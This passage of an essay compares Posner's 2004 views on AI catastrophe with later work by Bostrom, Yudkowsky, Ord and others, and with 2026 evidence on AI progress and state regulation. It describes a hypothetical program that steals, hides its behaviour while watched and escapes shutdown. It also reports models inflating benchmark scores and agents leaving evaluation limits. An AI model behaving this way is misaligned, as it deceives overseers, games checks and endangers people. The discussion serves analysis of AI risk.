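Stone notes that Posner offered his reforms for discussion, not for immediate action. In the book's last chapter, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner wrote that the total danger would be greater in several decades, so there was time to prepare, "but we must begin".

The Center for Catastrophic-Risk Assessment and Response fits AI best, because it would not need to know in advance which danger mattered most. It could also help with what Posner called the "imagination cost". In the talk described in Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), he said these hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously". A permanent staff whose job was to think about them would find it easier to take them seriously.

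He also wanted a science court to review dangerous government research projects and a federal board with the power to forbid research that posed an undue risk. A hostile review quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) called his ideas "surprisingly impractical". They are practical enough for particle accelerators, which governments fund and which can be reviewed before they are switched on. AI is harder, since private companies do much of the research and no single experiment marks the point of danger. The court would not cover those companies, because it would review only government projects. The board could regulate them if its powers covered private work. It would do best to act before a company trains a large system, because training requires enormous data centers and the finished program is easy to copy.

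His other proposals would help less. Restricting what foreigners can study in American science programs might keep knowledge from terrorists, but a robot uprising could happen without anyone intending it. He also wanted an international environmental agency under the United Nations to enforce a modified Kyoto Protocol. This agency could be a model for an AI treaty, though inspectors would first have to agree on what to measure.

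Posner also favored a tax on carbon emissions, mainly to push companies to invent cleaner technology. Jones raises the possibility of a similar tax on the specialized chips that AI runs on, with the revenue going to safety research. The money would be useful, but the incentive would be weaker than that of a carbon tax, which rewards companies for polluting less. Companies could reduce what they owe under a chip tax by using fewer chips, without making their machines any safer.

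## How later arguments about AI risk differ from Posner's

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) treated dangerous machines more carefully two years before *Catastrophe* came out. It defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Posner's category is wider because it includes the collapse of an advanced civilization that might later recover. Bostrom discussed many of the same dangers as Posner but ranked them very differently. It is unconfirmed whether Posner used the paper.

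### Bostrom's ranking in 2002

Bostrom listed the ways humanity might die out suddenly, roughly from most to least probable. Superintelligence with badly chosen goals came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, a nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. The dangers that Posner later analyzed at length all ranked lower, with engineered germs fifth, accelerator accidents eighth, asteroids tenth and runaway warming eleventh. Bostrom offered the order as a starting point for discussion and gave no separate figure for AI. He thought it would be misguided to put the total existential risk below 25 percent.

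Bostrom expected the harm to come from a mistake. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. This is closer to Posner's salmon example than to his chess example, because the machine acts only to get material. Unlike the salmon example, it also explains why a machine might need so much material.

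Bostrom discussed a conventional war with robots only in a footnote, where he wrote that there was an extremely small chance of robots with roughly human ability exterminating us in one. Posner's robots were more intelligent than that, so the footnote doesn't quite rule out his scenario, though it is hard to see why a machine far more intelligent than any human general would choose open war.

Bostrom also had a reason to distrust the war story. Films need heroes who have a chance, so they show many robot armies and hardly any sudden extinctions, which makes the duller scenarios seem far-fetched to audiences. Posner complained that fiction makes people dismiss catastrophes altogether. Both effects can occur at once, and Posner's borrowings from *The Matrix* and *Terminator 3* seem to be an example of the one Bostrom described.

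Bostrom wanted a public watchdog that could order reviews of hazardous physics experiments in advance, much as Posner later did. On AI, he took nearly the opposite position from Joy, who wanted scientists to give up the research. Bostrom thought that bans would not stop everyone, and that governments should instead speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. He thought superintelligence was worth speeding up because it could help against the other dangers. That works only if the first superintelligence is safe, and he said little in 2002 about how to make it safe.

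Posner and Bostrom disagreed most deeply about what counts as a disaster. Posner suspected that turning people into "near-gods" might be a form of extinction. Bostrom considered it an existential disaster if humanity permanently failed to reach a "posthuman" condition, with much longer lives and greater abilities. The same future could therefore be a catastrophe for Posner and a success for Bostrom, so a probability estimated under one definition can't simply be used for the other.

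### Harm without hostility

Yudkowsky (2008) gave mistaken goals a full chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, in the same volume as Posner's chapter. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with the safety of future AI. He thought the greatest danger was that people would believe they understood AI before they did. One way to make this mistake is to imagine a machine with human motives, such as a desire to rule others. Posner's examples of zoos and slaves fit that description better than his salmon example does.

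Yudkowsky criticized, among others, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and gestures, and then take it as their reward. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006) responded to a draft of the chapter in *Reply to AIRisk*, objecting that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from rewards, with one particular kind of neural network. Even if Hibbard was right about this, somebody still has to specify a reward that picks out happiness itself and not just its outward signs.

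Yudkowsky also thought machines might overtake people very quickly. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine smart enough to improve itself would then find further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion. Posner's "several generations from now" is a guess about when robots might win a war, not an estimate of how long people would have between the first machine as clever as they are and one they could not control.

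Yudkowsky gave no probability. He pointed out that astronomers can estimate asteroid risk from the record of past impacts, and physicists can use well-tested theories to put limits on the risk of accelerator accidents, but there is nothing like either for AI. Posner relied on these kinds of evidence for two of his four examples. Yudkowsky thought their absence was a reason to worry more, and he wanted researchers to learn how to give a machine sound goals before anyone built a powerful one.

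Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the case for AI risk in general terms. Its first main claim is that intelligence and goals can vary independently. A machine could be very good at achieving its goals and still pursue something trivial, so we can't count on an intelligent machine to discover that human welfare matters. Its second is that very different goals lead to many of the same intermediate steps. A machine is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it has more money, materials and computing power, and if nobody switches it off.

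Suppose a company asks a program in a data center to prove a theorem, and the program pursues nothing else. More computers would help, so it breaks into some and rents others with stolen money. Its operators would shut it down if they noticed, so it behaves well whenever they are watching. It uses front companies to pay contractors to build chip factories and power plants, and the contractors think they are working for ordinary businesses. By the time the plants have ruined the world's farmland, nobody can stop the program, even though it has no robot body and no ill will toward anyone.

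Bostrom called the moment when such a machine stops cooperating the treacherous turn. If he is right that it could happen, good behavior in a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave, and ordinary testing will not show whether the strong one is safe.

A reasonable reply is that engineers choose systems for being useful, so the mere possibility of a mind with a strange goal does not show that they will build one. A program with a modest task and a deadline would also gain little by taking over the planet. The argument for risk is strongest for machines that pursue open-ended goals over long periods. Companies want agents that can do this, so the danger is narrower than the argument suggests, but it remains.

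Bostrom thought the transition from human-level machines to superintelligence would probably be fast. He did not estimate the overall probability of disaster, but he reported surveys in which experts gave even odds of human-level machines by about 2040. He divided the remedies into limiting what a machine can do, for instance by isolating it, and shaping its goals. He trusted limits only as a stopgap. Both approaches pose engineering problems, as the blogger who complained about *Catastrophe* in 2005 had suspected.

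### From one in ten to near certainty

Unlike Posner, the philosopher Toby Ord put a number on the risk from AI. His 2020 book *The Precipice* estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in a million from asteroids and comets, and 1 in 6 from all causes. Posner had examined asteroids and comets in detail and mostly passed over AI, which on Ord's estimates was 100,000 times as likely to cause such a catastrophe.

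The asteroid figure comes largely from astronomy and the AI figure from Ord's own judgment, so the ratio is much less exact than it looks. Ord got 1 in 10 by multiplying a roughly 50 percent chance that machines would surpass humans within the century by a 20 percent chance that humanity would not survive the change. Someone who now thinks such machines are nearly certain to arrive by 2120, but keeps the 20 percent estimate, would get about 1 in 5.

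Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the strongest recent statement of the danger in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title is their conclusion. They argue that engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and that its drives are a side effect of this process rather than goals anyone wrote. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply none. A superintelligence might likewise satisfy its drives in ways that have just as little to do with what its makers rewarded.

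In Stone's paraphrase, Posner describes someone programming a robot with a dangerous algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a catastrophe could happen without anyone doing this, and that careful programmers would offer little protection.

The dispute is over whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. Developers can find bad behavior in today's models and train it away, and their methods may keep improving along with the models. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the first system able to overpower humanity will be in a situation no earlier system was in, and people will get only one try. This is a serious argument for caution, but it doesn't justify near certainty, because it shows only that the methods might fail at the critical moment. They propose an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, with controls on the computing hardware. Their proposal resembles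 Joy's, except that inspectors could count the hardware.

### Posner's timing against the evidence of 2026

If Posner meant human generations, he had in mind about the end of this century. The best-known measure of recent progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. They defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, as of METR's November 2026 update, the best models can finish tasks that take a person several working days, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

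The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a thirty-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But all the growth since March 2025 has been beyond this easier range, so the unevenness does not explain it away.

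A more serious doubt is whether success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff thought none of the designs were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

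In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that, for tasks models complete 80 percent of the time, extrapolations from METR's measure give lengths 33 times those OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times Google's. Errors that large matter to anyone planning for next year. But if task lengths in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half. Naam finds that they are growing more slowly, so the delay could be much longer, but it would have to be enormous to support a forecast measured in human generations.

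Good's intelligence explosion depends above all on AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's direct test of whether AI models can do this work. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours each on specialized chips and told them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. It compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for the extra time it took, the better model's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain.

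Both models also reran nearly identical experiments so that luck would improve their scores, and transcripts show that they recognized this effect. Newer models that had probably memorized the human paper still failed to match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they call recent progress "exceptionally fast". Posner said the hard part was software, and this evidence suggests that people still have to do much of that work.

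Other evidence from the same autumn is more alarming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a METR investigation which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's investigators had found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The result is compatible with Epoch's, because a tool can make researchers much faster long before it can replace them. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, could fully automate the work.

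Forecasters draw very different dates from this evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 a company will probably be better off with only AI researchers than with only the world's best human researchers. They relied heavily on the redacted METR investigation, which is a reason for caution about that date. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in November 2026, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

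Even 2040 is only thirty-six years after *Catastrophe*, little more than one human generation, so Posner's phrase fits the forecasts only if he meant generations of robots. That date also falls well within the fifty years that his rule for waiting would require.

A disaster would also require people to lose control, so none of these dates is a forecast of one. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had gone outside the limits of an evaluation, apparently to learn how it was scored. This is very far from conquest, but it fits Bostrom's argument better than Posner's war scenario, because the agents had no robot bodies and no evident goal of hurting anyone.

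### Institutions, resilience and the law

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society but expect people and organizations to determine how quickly. Two of them had already argued this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as something like a separate species. This directly challenges Posner's salmon analogy. They want a broad set of defenses centered on resilience, society's ability to withstand damage and recover from it. Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, would be only one part.

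Evidence from ordinary workplaces supports these later arguments about pace. Posner's point about resources also supports them in a way, since for now people run the factories that a hostile machine would need. But human control of the factories offers less protection as people hand over more of the work to machines, and competition gives them a strong reason to do so.

Resilience has a different limit. A society can recover from a power failure or an epidemic and prepare better for the next one, but Bostrom argued in 2002 that nobody can learn from an existential disaster by trial and error. Resilience could still stop some disasters partway, for example if a misused AI system helped someone make a germ and hospitals contained the outbreak. It is a sound approach to most of the harm AI might do, but it is not a complete defense against extinction. This objection applies only to relying on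 resilience alone, which Kapoor and colleagues don't propose.

Posner also trusted institutions, but he wanted public ones with veto power. Current American law relies more on disclosure and inspection. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company covered. An economist of Posner's school would doubt that such a fine deters anyone, though a company might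 fear the publicity more than the fine.

These laws do cover private companies, but they are much weaker than the federal board Posner proposed. The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, a year after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outdo human researchers. Their effect will depend on what auditors can see and publish. METR saw a great deal at Anthropic, but the company decided how much of it the public could read.
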